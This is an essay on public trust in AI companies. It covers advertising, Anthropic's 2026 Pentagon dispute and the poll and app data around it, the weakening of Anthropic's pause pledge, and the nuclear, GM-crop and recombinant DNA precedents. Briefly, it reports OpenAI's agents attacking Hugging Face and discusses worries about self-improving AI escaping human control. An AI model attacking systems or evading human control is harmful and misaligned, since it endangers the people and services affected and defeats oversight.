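Ordinary advertising can also show people what a product does. In Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026), Paul Argenti, a Dartmouth professor and expert on corporate reputation, recalled Google's early advertisements showing a father messaging his daughter. Axios contrasts these ads with the message it hears from AI companies, that people must adopt AI or be left behind. Argenti thinks the first company to understand how to shape its product's message will win.

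But Google later had trouble with a very similar scene. During the 2024 Olympics it ran an advertisement in which a father asked its chatbot, Gemini, to help his daughter write a fan letter to the hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. Many viewers thought the child should write her own letter, and Google stopped showing the advertisement during Olympic broadcasts.

The letter, the patient tutor and the cure for loneliness were all easy to picture, but in each case AI took over something people may prefer to do with or for one another. By contrast, few patients would mind if a machine helped find a tumor on a scan. That may be why some concrete uses win people over and others put them off, though this is a guess based on a handful of cases.

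No published experiment appears to have compared the two styles of AI advertisement directly. Researchers could do this by writing four advertisements for the same company, one for each combination in the table above, and showing each to a different randomly chosen group. They would need to ask about trust in the company as well as interest in the product. AI companies may have run such tests privately, since advertisers often test several versions before paying to broadcast one.

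## Does what a company does count for more than what it says?

In late February 2026, Anthropic lost a $200 million contract with the US military because it refused to remove two limits on how the military could use its models. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic. Pollsters and firms that track apps were already measuring public opinion that week, so their figures give some idea of how people react when an AI company acts on its stated principles at its own expense.

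### The refusal and its price

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, insisted that its suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans, even where the law permits it. He noted that the government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Anthropic also ruled out fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human, because current AI is "simply not reliable enough".

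The refusal was narrower than some of its admirers may have realized. The military was already using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and Amodei wanted that work to continue. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, and had offered to help make them more reliable. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in mid-March US forces were still using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran.

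President Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which a foreign adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. According to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the arms maker Lockheed Martin said it would look for other suppliers, while Microsoft decided it could keep working with Anthropic outside defense. Amodei had listed the designation among the government's threats when he refused, so he knew roughly what he was risking. The damage may have been smaller than it first appeared, because Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. Anthropic still challenged it in court.

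OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out the same two limits as Anthropic's, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI thought its contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work. But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes", and it barred AI from directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy requires human control. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, a senior official said these terms were the same compromise Anthropic had rejected. On March 2, OpenAI added a ban on deliberately monitoring Americans with commercially bought data, the loophole Amodei had described. Altman conceded that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

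### Anthropic's gain and OpenAI's loss

Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States on Saturday, February 28, and the most popular app across all American phones by Monday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. Anthropic said that more than a million people signed up each day that week. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store rose by 775 percent that Saturday, and Digiday's *In graphic detail* reports that uninstalls of the app in the United States rose by 295 percent.

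These percentages sound enormous partly because they are given without a starting number. If one ChatGPT user in 10,000 normally deletes the app on a given day (an invented figure), a 295 percent rise would mean about four in 10,000 did. On Sunday, March 1, Claude's downloads rose 69 percent to 185,510, but ChatGPT's also rose, by nearly 4 percent to 312,210.

The media-monitoring firm Pulsar scored how positive the public conversation about each company was between February 20 and March 4. Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9 out of 100 after the refusal and OpenAI's deal, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. The gap grew by 8.9 points, mostly because OpenAI's score fell. Digiday does not explain how Pulsar calculates the scores, and people who post about a company are rarely typical of the public.

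Still, Morning Consult's tracking, which measures trust more directly, shows a similar pattern. In the year to March and April, net trust rose slightly for Anthropic and fell by slightly more for OpenAI. The dispute may not have caused these changes, since they cover a whole year. But if the refusal had led a large part of the public to trust Anthropic, its score should have risen more. Most adults still had no opinion of the company.

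Earlier research found that bad news often affects trust more than good news, which could explain why OpenAI lost more than Anthropic gained. OpenAI's critics also thought it was worse to take a military contract just after the government had punished a competitor for holding out than simply to keep one. The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) notes that some of OpenAI's own employees criticized the deal and its head of hardware resigned in protest. Almost 40 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a court brief affirming the risks that Anthropic's two limits were meant to address. They knew the technology well and were supporting a competitor, so their judgment deserves more weight than a surge of downloads.

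### Why people took Anthropic's side

Anthropic gave something up by refusing, and people may have concluded from this that it meant what it said about safety. But some of the same figures have other plausible explanations.

Claude was already becoming popular. It ranked 131st among free iPhone apps in the United States on January 30 and spent most of February in the top 20. The rate at which users abandoned it fell from 55 percent in August 2025 to 36 percent in February 2026, probably more because of the product than the company's principles. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* also credits several product launches with winning over businesses.

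Publicity must have helped too. Trump denounced Anthropic as a "Radical Left AI company", which could have made millions of people who had never heard of Claude curious about it. The app is free, so people might have downloaded it out of curiosity or irritation with OpenAI more than trust in Anthropic. However, publicity for Claude doesn't explain why people deleted ChatGPT.

Dislike of the government might explain why people left ChatGPT. On social media, some people leaving ChatGPT mentioned that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a political group supporting Trump. Two polls give a better idea of how much politics mattered. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports a survey of 1,976 adults that ITIF commissioned from Morning Consult. It was conducted on February 25, the day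 before Amodei published his refusal. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports a survey of 1,541 registered voters conducted from March 8 to 12.

| Source and date | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, February 25 | Technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government disagrees | 73% | 65% |
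| ITIF, February 25 | AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used | 58% | 43% |
| ITIF, February 25 | Penalizing Anthropic is government overreach (people aware of the dispute) | 57% | 39% |
| Change Research, March 8–12 | Sides with Anthropic over Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | 78% | 14% |

The parties differ by 8 points when the question is about technology companies in general, and by 64 points when it names Anthropic and a member of Trump's cabinet. The wording alone may not account for the jump, because the last row comes from a different poll and Trump had attacked Anthropic in the meantime. Some Republicans also objected that a company that accepts a defense contract shouldn't then restrict how the military uses the product, an objection unrelated to loyalty to Trump.

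But Republicans mostly agreed with Anthropic about weapons. In February, 81 percent of Republicans and the same share of Democrats said a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force. Many of the 62 percent who sided with Hegseth in March must have held that view. A Republican who saw the refusal as defiance of Trump would have taken it as evidence of Anthropic's politics rather than its concern for safety. Amodei can't have helped by suggesting in an internal note that the government was punishing Anthropic for not giving Trump "dictator-like praise". He apologized for the note.

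Overall, 47 percent of voters sided with Anthropic, 31 percent sided with Hegseth and 21 percent were unsure. Siding with a company is different from trusting it, since someone might think the Pentagon was bullying Anthropic and still not want Anthropic to decide how AI develops. In the February survey, only 14 percent chose AI companies as the institution they trusted most with decisions about AI. The dispute doesn't seem to have permanently divided opinion of Anthropic along party lines. Republicans and Democrats scored the company almost equally in the reputation ranking that Axios published in May.

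OpenAI's experience is the best evidence that conduct mattered. People who simply wanted a company that opposed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons could have chosen either OpenAI or Anthropic, since OpenAI publicly claimed the same limits and more. But only Anthropic had given up money for them. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI also looked friendlier to Trump and few people had probably read its contract. It still suggests that stating a principle is not enough when a competitor has just taken a financial loss for the same one.

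We know little about how long any of this lasted. Pulsar's published scores end on March 4, and a weekend jump in uninstalls is weak evidence about the following month. Among organizations that pay for generative AI, the share using Anthropic rose from 29 percent to 56 percent in the year to March 2026, but the dispute can account for only the last few weeks of that rise. OpenAI was still well ahead at 84 percent.

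### The promise to pause

Two days before Amodei published his refusal, Anthropic weakened a promise much more closely tied to his warnings of catastrophe. Since September 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing extreme risks, had specified levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

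The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Its main argument is that the danger depends on every developer. If one company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admits that this had not yet happened.

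Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the tests were too ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer easily show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Governments had also been slow to act. Some safeguards for later levels, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable states, might be impossible for any one company to achieve. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards so loosely that it was sure to comply, but thought this would violate the spirit of the policy.

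These are serious reasons, and a company that changes an unworkable rule in public deserves some credit. The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, which gives people more to check than a pledge about a future emergency. But according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" as a reason for the change, and it already had competitors when it made the promise. The promise was valuable to outsiders because it was supposed to hold when keeping it became difficult.

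A company that promises to pause gives up almost nothing until it has to pause. Anthropic never reached that point, and it kept the power to rewrite the promise, so outsiders never learned whether it would have paused. The Pentagon's deadline forced the company to choose immediately, and outsiders could see the money and the consequences involved.

People who follow AI closely noticed the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in great detail, reports that many of them thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, so the damage may have spread to companies that had changed nothing. Digiday suggests that the wider public was responding to "the fight it can see" and not to the fine print. That is plausible, but the published results of the two polls don't include a question about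 the pause, so we can't tell how many people knew or cared about it. In February, 56 percent of Americans told Morning Consult they had heard little or nothing even about the dispute with the Pentagon.

### "Not a safe AI company"

By the autumn, critics were comparing Anthropic's conduct with its warnings item by item. After someone leaked a draft AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed nine reasons to doubt the company. They included its weakened pause commitment, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the bill, which would override parts of state law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's list and Amodei's reply.

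Amodei answered by listing nine decisions that had made AI safer to Anthropic's disadvantage, including the clash with the Pentagon, support for California's AI safety law and refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. He had written in February that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue, probably more than the Pentagon contract was worth. Anthropic had also withheld its powerful Mythos models from general release between February and June while it improved its protections against cyberattacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei thought this delay had probably lost Anthropic much of its lead of several months over competitors.

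He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's points better, but defended the change to the pause commitment as necessary flexibility. He argued more broadly that a company must be at the frontier to raise the industry's standards. Mowshowitz agrees that the nine decisions involved sacrifices, but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them. Amodei also acknowledged that people could find ulterior motives for each decision. For instance, a listener who suspects that Anthropic held Mythos back to make it seem more powerful will not count the delay as a sacrifice.

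On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The nonprofit had also organized the extinction warning Amodei signed in 2023. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

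The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Nate Soares, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, observes that they rarely agree on anything about AI. Their disagreements make them harder to dismiss as a single faction, although some run AI businesses and many had opposed Anthropic's approach from the start. Their signatures don't measure public trust. Investors didn't seem to mind either. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day, the most any company has raised in a first sale of shares.

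The organizers acknowledge that Anthropic's competitors are also racing to build self-improving AI. They single Anthropic out because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". The same conduct therefore creates a wider credibility gap for Anthropic than for a company that had never warned anyone. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (So8res, 2026) argues that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

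In his November essay, Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers build AI, including how they test it and whether they are willing to hold a model back. If he is right, Anthropic can warn of disaster and keep building without contradicting itself. But this makes its own conduct the main evidence for its argument, and in February it had weakened a promise to hold models back.

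The gap between what a company says and what it does is hard to close, even by promising less. A less ambitious claim may be more accurate and still hurt a company's credibility if people remember the earlier one. In February, Anthropic brought its promises closer to what it thought it could deliver, and critics compared the new promises with the old ones. It got a similar response when it admitted that AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studies robotics, agreed with Amodei about this, but told the Associated Press that "He caused this mess" by spending years exaggerating what the technology could do.

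Within days of the dispute, Sanders and Schneier argued in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) that people shouldn't conclude from it that one AI company is more ethical than another. They called instead for repairing democratic institutions. Anthropic's policy is partly consistent with this, since it suggests that outside bodies should ultimately decide whether a developer's case for safety is good enough. Until they do, the company can change its own rules, and it had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

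## What happened when the builders of earlier technologies spoke of world-changing stakes?

The public has heard AI companies' promises and warnings for barely a decade, too short a time to show how people will come to see them. Some earlier technologies have a longer record. In the 1950s a US official promised almost free electricity from nuclear power, and in 1998 the seed company Monsanto advertised genetically modified (GM) crops as a way to feed the world. In 1974 molecular biologists took the rarer step of warning that their own experiments might be dangerous, and they postponed some of them.

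### "Too cheap to meter"

President Dwight Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on December 8, 1953. He first warned that America's nuclear weapons already had far more explosive power than all the bombs and shells of the Second World War. He then proposed that governments contribute nuclear material to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and power stations. The Eisenhower Library describes his aim as turning the atom "from a scourge into a benefit for mankind". The agency opened in 1957.

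Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers in a 1954 speech that he expected the next generation to have electricity "too cheap to meter", to know of great famines only from history, and to live far longer "as disease yields". Amodei made two of the same predictions, about disease and lifespan, 70 years later.

The nuclear industry has spent decades trying to distance itself from the phrase "too cheap to meter". In 2003 the chairman of its trade association said it had "plagued" the industry, and argued that Strauss had meant fusion, the process that powers the sun, not fission, which powers today's reactors. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, writes in the agency's *Too Cheap to Meter* that Strauss's papers contain no evidence that he meant fusion. A few days after the speech, reporters asked Strauss about commercial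 power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors, and he said the day might be "close at hand". A year later he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

William Laurence, a Pulitzer Prize-winning science reporter at The New York Times, repeated the phrase in articles and a book. Electric utilities were less pleased. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. The trade magazine Electrical World called it a "delusion" that would make real costs harder to explain.

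Strauss had told the science writers that he was speaking only for himself, because "a serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions". By June 1956 he was criticizing proposals in Congress for a huge government program of atomic power stations, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Development of Atom Power*. Despite the disclaimer and his later caution, people largely continued to associate his forecast with the commission and the industry. An AI executive who offers a prediction as a personal opinion can probably expect the same.

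The unkept promise about nuclear power was not enough to destroy public trust. Americans kept getting electricity bills, yet their support for nuclear power lasted for more than 20 years. In June 1976 Californians rejected restrictions on new reactors by about two to one, and voters in six other states rejected similar measures that November. In July 1977, 69 percent of Americans told CBS News and The New York Times that they approved of building more nuclear plants.

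Then, on March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Approval fell to 46 percent in the same pollsters' April survey, and to 34 percent after the far worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986. Three Mile Island released little radiation, but the company running the plant played down the accident at first, and two days after the meltdown the governor advised pregnant women and small children nearby to leave. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that years without injury to the public had turned the belief that nuclear plants were safe into a conviction.

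People seem to have turned against nuclear power because they worried about its safety, not because Strauss had been wrong about its price. His phrase became damaging later, when critics used it as a joke, much as Zuckerberg's 2017 essay looked worse after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Public opinion was also only one of the reasons construction stopped. Utilities had been canceling reactor orders well before the accident because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly.

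The nuclear industry's conduct had always given people some reason to doubt its assurances. In 1957, Congress capped the total payout for any one accident at $560 million, with the government covering $500 million of that. The companies would not build without such protection, and they had a fair argument, since private insurers had no accident record to price the risk from. But if accepting liability makes a company's assurances more credible, asking for a cap has nearly the opposite effect.

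### Monsanto and the hungry

Monsanto's 1998 campaign is closer to what AI companies do now, because a private firm was trying to win over the public while selling a new technology. Monsanto spent £1 million on newspaper advertisements in Britain that summer. *Un caso di greenwashing ormai classico* (Bruno, 2022) describes one in The Independent, which argued that food biotechnology would feed future generations, while worrying about their hunger would not. Consultants for the company also asked prominent Africans to sign "Let the Harvest Begin", a statement for European newspapers. *Monsanto Sells Hunger* (Monbiot, 1998) quotes the statement as calling slowing the acceptance of biotechnology "a luxury our hungry world cannot afford". Monsanto's name appeared on the draft in very small print.

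Bruno and Monbiot are both hostile to Monsanto, but some of the people the company claimed to be helping also objected. African delegates to United Nations talks on plant genetic resources issued a statement protesting that companies were using the image of the hungry to sell a technology.

In France, Monsanto and its Swiss competitor Novartis bought full-page ads in the leading dailies around the time of a June 1998 citizens' conference on GM food, according to *OGM et information* (Prat, 2001), published by a group that campaigns on GM crops.

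The British advertisements were unusually open in that they invited readers to contact opposing organizations for another opinion, as Marketing Week's *Monsanto ad to face ASA investigation* notes. Bruno adds that these included Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth. This was an odd two-sided message because it told readers where to find the objections without answering them. Pointing to objections without answering them makes a message slightly less persuasive on average.

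Environmental groups and members of the public complained about Monsanto's advertisements to the Advertising Standards Authority, Britain's advertising regulator. McCann (1999) reports in *Watchdog tells Monsanto to stop making GM safety claim* that the regulator upheld four complaints in August 1999 and dismissed the rest. The best known concerned a claim that Monsanto had rigorously tested its crops for safety throughout its 20 years in biotechnology. The regulator found that before 1983 the company had been developing its techniques, not evaluating their effects on people or the environment.

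Monsanto (1999) listed the other problems in an apology. Some advertisements could have led readers to think that more than 20 countries, including Britain, had approved its GM potatoes and tomatoes, when the figure applied to its products as a whole. Another advertisement quoted academics accurately but did not make clear that experts disagreed about whether gene technology is just an extension of traditional plant breeding.

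A spokesman for the regulator said it had no problem with Monsanto clearly stating its beliefs, and that the complaints it upheld were about facts. The company could therefore say that biotechnology would feed the world, which nobody could check, but not that it had 20 years of safety tests. Concrete claims are useful to the public because they can be checked, though they can embarrass a careless company. The regulator did accept that Monsanto had enough evidence for its opinions about environmental benefits. *Gill's fury at Monsanto ad* (Tasker, 1998) reports that the company also withdrew an advertisement in which it had inserted the word "greatest" into a farmers' leader's praise of biotechnology.

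### What Monsanto's pollster found

By then Monsanto knew that the campaign had not won over the British public. In November 1998 Greenpeace obtained a leaked private report by Stanley Greenberg, a former pollster for Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, and Monsanto confirmed it was genuine. *Public rejects genetically modified food* (McCarthy, 1998) reported that the share of Britons who found GM food unacceptable had risen from 35 percent in 1997 to 44 percent before the summer and 51 percent afterward. Greenberg wrote that the collapse of public support had "overwhelmed" the advertisements.

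He didn't show that they had caused the rise. Roughly half of it came before the campaign, especially if the first figure was 38 percent, as BioWorld reports. The Prince of Wales attacked GM food that year, and in August a scientist, Arpad Pusztai, said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. Many people had made up their minds even earlier. Ipsos' *Public Attitudes Towards Genetic Engineering* reports that 53 percent of Britons in 1996, and 61 percent in 1998, disagreed that they would be happy to eat such food.

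Monsanto aimed the advertisements at what Greenberg described as Britain's "elite networks", and he found that they had some success there. Support was growing among members of Parliament and civil servants, and 70 percent of the MPs he surveyed reacted positively to GM foods. An AI company that judged its warnings by how ministers received them could likewise miss what voters thought.

Greenberg also found that supermarkets were furious. Monsanto had let GM soybeans reach Europe mixed with ordinary ones, so shops couldn't offer customers a choice. It had then left the shops to win the public over. One executive complained of products "foisted upon us".

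### Was it mad cow disease?

BSE, or mad cow disease, is the most serious rival explanation. In March 1996, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government announced that the disease had probably passed from cattle to people. The first American GM soybeans reached Europe that autumn, and the French newspaper Libération reported their arrival under the headline "Beware of mad soya!"

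Greenberg thought the beef crisis had made the public lose confidence in scientists and regulators. His evidence came from focus groups, where telling people that British food safety agencies had approved a seed made them support Monsanto's products less, according to edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops*. A company can hardly reassure people by citing a regulator they distrust. AI companies that call for official testing are relying on agencies that many Americans don't trust much either.

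But BSE can't account for everything. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2002) reports on 55 focus groups held in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 1998 and 2000. Participants saw BSE as typical of how institutions behave, and could name other examples. Their views were much the same in all five countries, though the public argument was far fiercer in some than in others.

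Participants also had doubts unrelated to cattle. They admired the aim of helping poor countries but saw the talk of feeding the world as manipulative marketing. Some asked why, if that was the main benefit, American companies were "flooding" a continent that already produced too much food. The project's full *PABE Final report* adds that participants thought food manufacturers and biotechnology firms got the benefits while consumers and the environment took the risks. One said people might be willing to try GM tomatoes if tomatoes were about to go extinct.

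The same participants were more favorable to GM medicines because they thought a medicine helps a patient who needs it, comes with a leaflet listing side effects, and can be stopped if something goes wrong. *Biotechnology and the European public*, using a November 1999 survey, likewise found Europeans increasingly opposed to GM food but still supportive of medical uses. If BSE had simply destroyed faith in science, support for medical uses should have fallen too. According to Nanowerk's *Europeans and biotechnologies in 2010* (2010), the 1990s crisis of confidence had mostly passed by 2010, but entrenched views about GM food remained. BSE probably made people quicker to suspect Monsanto, and the way GM food arrived then confirmed the suspicion.

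In France the government made things worse. Marris (2000) recounts in *Swings and roundabouts* that the government authorized the sale of a GM maize on February 4, 1997, then refused eight days later to let farmers grow it, and never gave an official reason. So the French controversy was more than a year old when the full-page advertisements appeared.

### "Too often we forgot to listen"

In October 1999 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, spoke by video link to a Greenpeace conference in London. According to *The Pharmageddon Riddle* (Specter, 2000), he said that people had understandably taken the company's confidence for "condescension or indeed arrogance" and that "too often we forgot to listen". The Irish Times' *Monsanto comes clean at a forum of its foes* reports that he also conceded that the company seemed to have antagonized more people than it had persuaded.

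The apology came after most of the damage was done. European markets were closing to Monsanto, and its shares fell from a high of $63 to $35 by the end of the year. Shapiro had also promised never to use "Terminator" technology, which would make a crop's seeds sterile so that farmers had to buy new ones. But Monsanto did not own the patent, and nobody knew whether the technology would work, so the company gave up little by promising this. Greenpeace's British director, Peter Melchett, responded by offering to join forces if the company gave up GM crops altogether.

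Novartis also sold GM seeds but escaped much of the anger. Its chief executive, Daniel Vasella, who had just stopped using GM ingredients in the company's baby food, told Specter, "We are not missionaries. We sell things." Melchett's stated reason for singling out Monsanto was unrelated to how executives talked. He said other companies could survive without GM crops, but he doubted that Monsanto could. If campaigners against AI reason the same way, OpenAI and Anthropic have more to fear than Google, regardless of what each company says.

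It may also help if people outside the companies make the case for a technology. In June 1998, as Monsanto was advertising in Britain, Swiss voters rejected a ban on genetic engineering by two to one. In the talk *Selling a Revolution*, Holder (1999), a campaigner against the technology, attributes this to a coalition of scientists, doctors, patients and farmers, with the companies in the background. But the Swiss debate was largely about medical research, which was popular across Europe anyway.

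### The scientists who stopped

Monsanto's seeds depended on recombinant DNA, the technique of cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen developed it in 1973, using bacteria to copy the combined DNA. In July 1974 they and nine other scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, used a letter in the journal Science to ask researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria, which might then spread it.

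Berg's letter was far more specific than the 2023 statement on AI extinction. It named the experiments to pause and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, to write rules. It also proposed an international meeting to decide what to do next. Berg had already postponed his own experiment with a monkey tumor virus after a colleague objected. Other laboratories appear to have respected the pause.

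In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with a few lawyers and a group of journalists. They agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Riskier work would require more tightly sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do at all. In June 1976, the NIH turned these ideas into detailed guidelines that scientists had to follow to get its funding.

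The warning led to rules remarkably quickly, but scientists designed nearly all of the process. They left biological weapons and the ethics of altering people off the agenda, and hardly anyone who might live near a laboratory took part.

Neighbors in Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned that Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately risky experiments in an old building infested with ants. Some of Harvard's own biologists opposed it, including the Nobel laureate George Wald. On June 23, 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines, the city council held a packed hearing. Mayor Alfred Vellucci worried that the experiments could produce an incurable disease, or even a monster. In July the council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, and later extended the halt.

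The city then appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a doctor, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. None of them worked with recombinant DNA. The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead, with a few safeguards beyond those of the NIH, and in February the council made the board's conditions law.

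Berg argued in Nature in 2008 that the scientists had won the public's trust because the people raising the alarm had the most reason to want to be left alone. The lawyer running for mayor was more persuasive for much the same reason. But Berg was not a neutral judge, and his account only partly fits what happened in Cambridge. The warning helped alarm the city, and residents did not accept the scientists' own solution. They accepted the research after people with no stake in it had examined the risks and the city had gained the power to enforce its conditions.

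As a result, the scientists faced months of delay and lost some control, though less than many of them had feared. Congress considered more than a dozen bills and passed none. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978 as evidence accumulated that the experiments were safer than people had thought. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, later regretted signing the letter. Cambridge became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology, so strict local rules at least did not drive the industry away.

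### Who spoke, who took the risk and who gained

| | Nuclear power | GM crops | Recombinant DNA | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who spoke | A president and a government agency's chairman | A company selling seeds | Scientists doing the research | Chief executives selling the product |
| Who bore the risk | People near reactors, and taxpayers above the insured amount | Consumers and the environment, in the public's view | Laboratory staff and neighbors | Users, workers and, if the warnings are right, everyone |
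| Who stood to gain | Utilities, reactor makers and electricity customers | Seed companies and farmers | Scientists, patients and later companies | Companies, investors and users |
| Pause or outside rule | No pause; one agency promoted and regulated reactors until 1975 | No pause by the company; a European moratorium in 1999 | A voluntary pause, then federal and city rules | Delayed releases, voluntary policies and some early laws |

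None of the three is a very close match for AI. Nuclear officials told people that reactors were safe, so Three Mile Island contradicted them. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it supported what AI executives had been saying about the danger. A serious AI accident might therefore make the executives' warnings more credible while making people less willing to rely on their companies. Most people also never dealt with a reactor, whereas people who use a chatbot can form their own opinion of it.

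Chatbot users also differ from the Europeans who ate Monsanto's soybeans, often without being able to tell, and got no benefit they could notice. The economist Michael Lipton told Specter that electricity would have seemed pointless too if its first two products had been the electric chair and the cattle prod. The comparison with Monsanto works better for people who never chose AI, such as an office worker whose employer adopts it or a family living near a data center. Monsanto also promised food for people far from its audience. A promise to cure cancer is harder to dismiss as hypocrisy because the cure could help the person reading the promise.

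Recombinant DNA is the closest precedent for builders warning about their own technology, and money is a large part of what separates that case from AI. Stanford did apply for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's technique within months of the letter, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. But in the summer of 1974 that industry did not yet exist, and the scientists giving the warning were plainly delaying their own work. AI executives give their warnings while selling the product and raising billions to improve it.

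The field was also small enough in 1974 for one letter to reach nearly everyone who could do the experiments, and for one public agency to control much of the funding. Since almost everyone stopped together, nobody fell far behind a competitor. Anthropic said it weakened its promise to pause mainly because no such arrangement existed.

The biologists could also test fairly quickly whether weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and within a few years the results were reassuring enough to justify looser rules. AI developers have no comparable test of whether people could keep control of a system much more capable than themselves, so a pause that depended on the answer could last far longer than the seven months between Berg's letter and Asilomar.

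## How do investors shape what AI companies say?

Unlike the biologists who paused their experiments in 1974, companies building advanced AI have shareholders to consider and need enormous amounts of outside money. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had computing commitments of $895.4 billion by November 2026, about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash at $131 billion. A company whose commitments so far exceed its cash has to keep investors believing that AI will be worth a great deal.

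### How a warning could raise money

Many people suspect that executives talk about danger because it attracts capital. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, from March 2026, describes the argument that if AI is immensely powerful and even dangerous, only a few companies can build it safely. This argument appeals to investors but frightens consumers.

A worker and an investor can hear the same forecast very differently. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 million entry-level office workers earn $50,000 a year, and an executive predicts that AI will replace half of them. The worker hears that five million people will lose their jobs, while the investor hears that employers will save $250 billion a year in wages. If employers pay AI companies 20 cents for every dollar saved, those companies will gain $50 billion a year in new revenue.

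The danger affects how many companies share this money. Twenty-five competitors would get $2 billion each on average, but if customers and governments trust only four firms with such a dangerous technology, the average rises to $12.5 billion. Danger also makes the need for money urgent. Amodei has argued that the responsible course is to build the most powerful AI, with strong safeguards, before less careful competitors do. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion.

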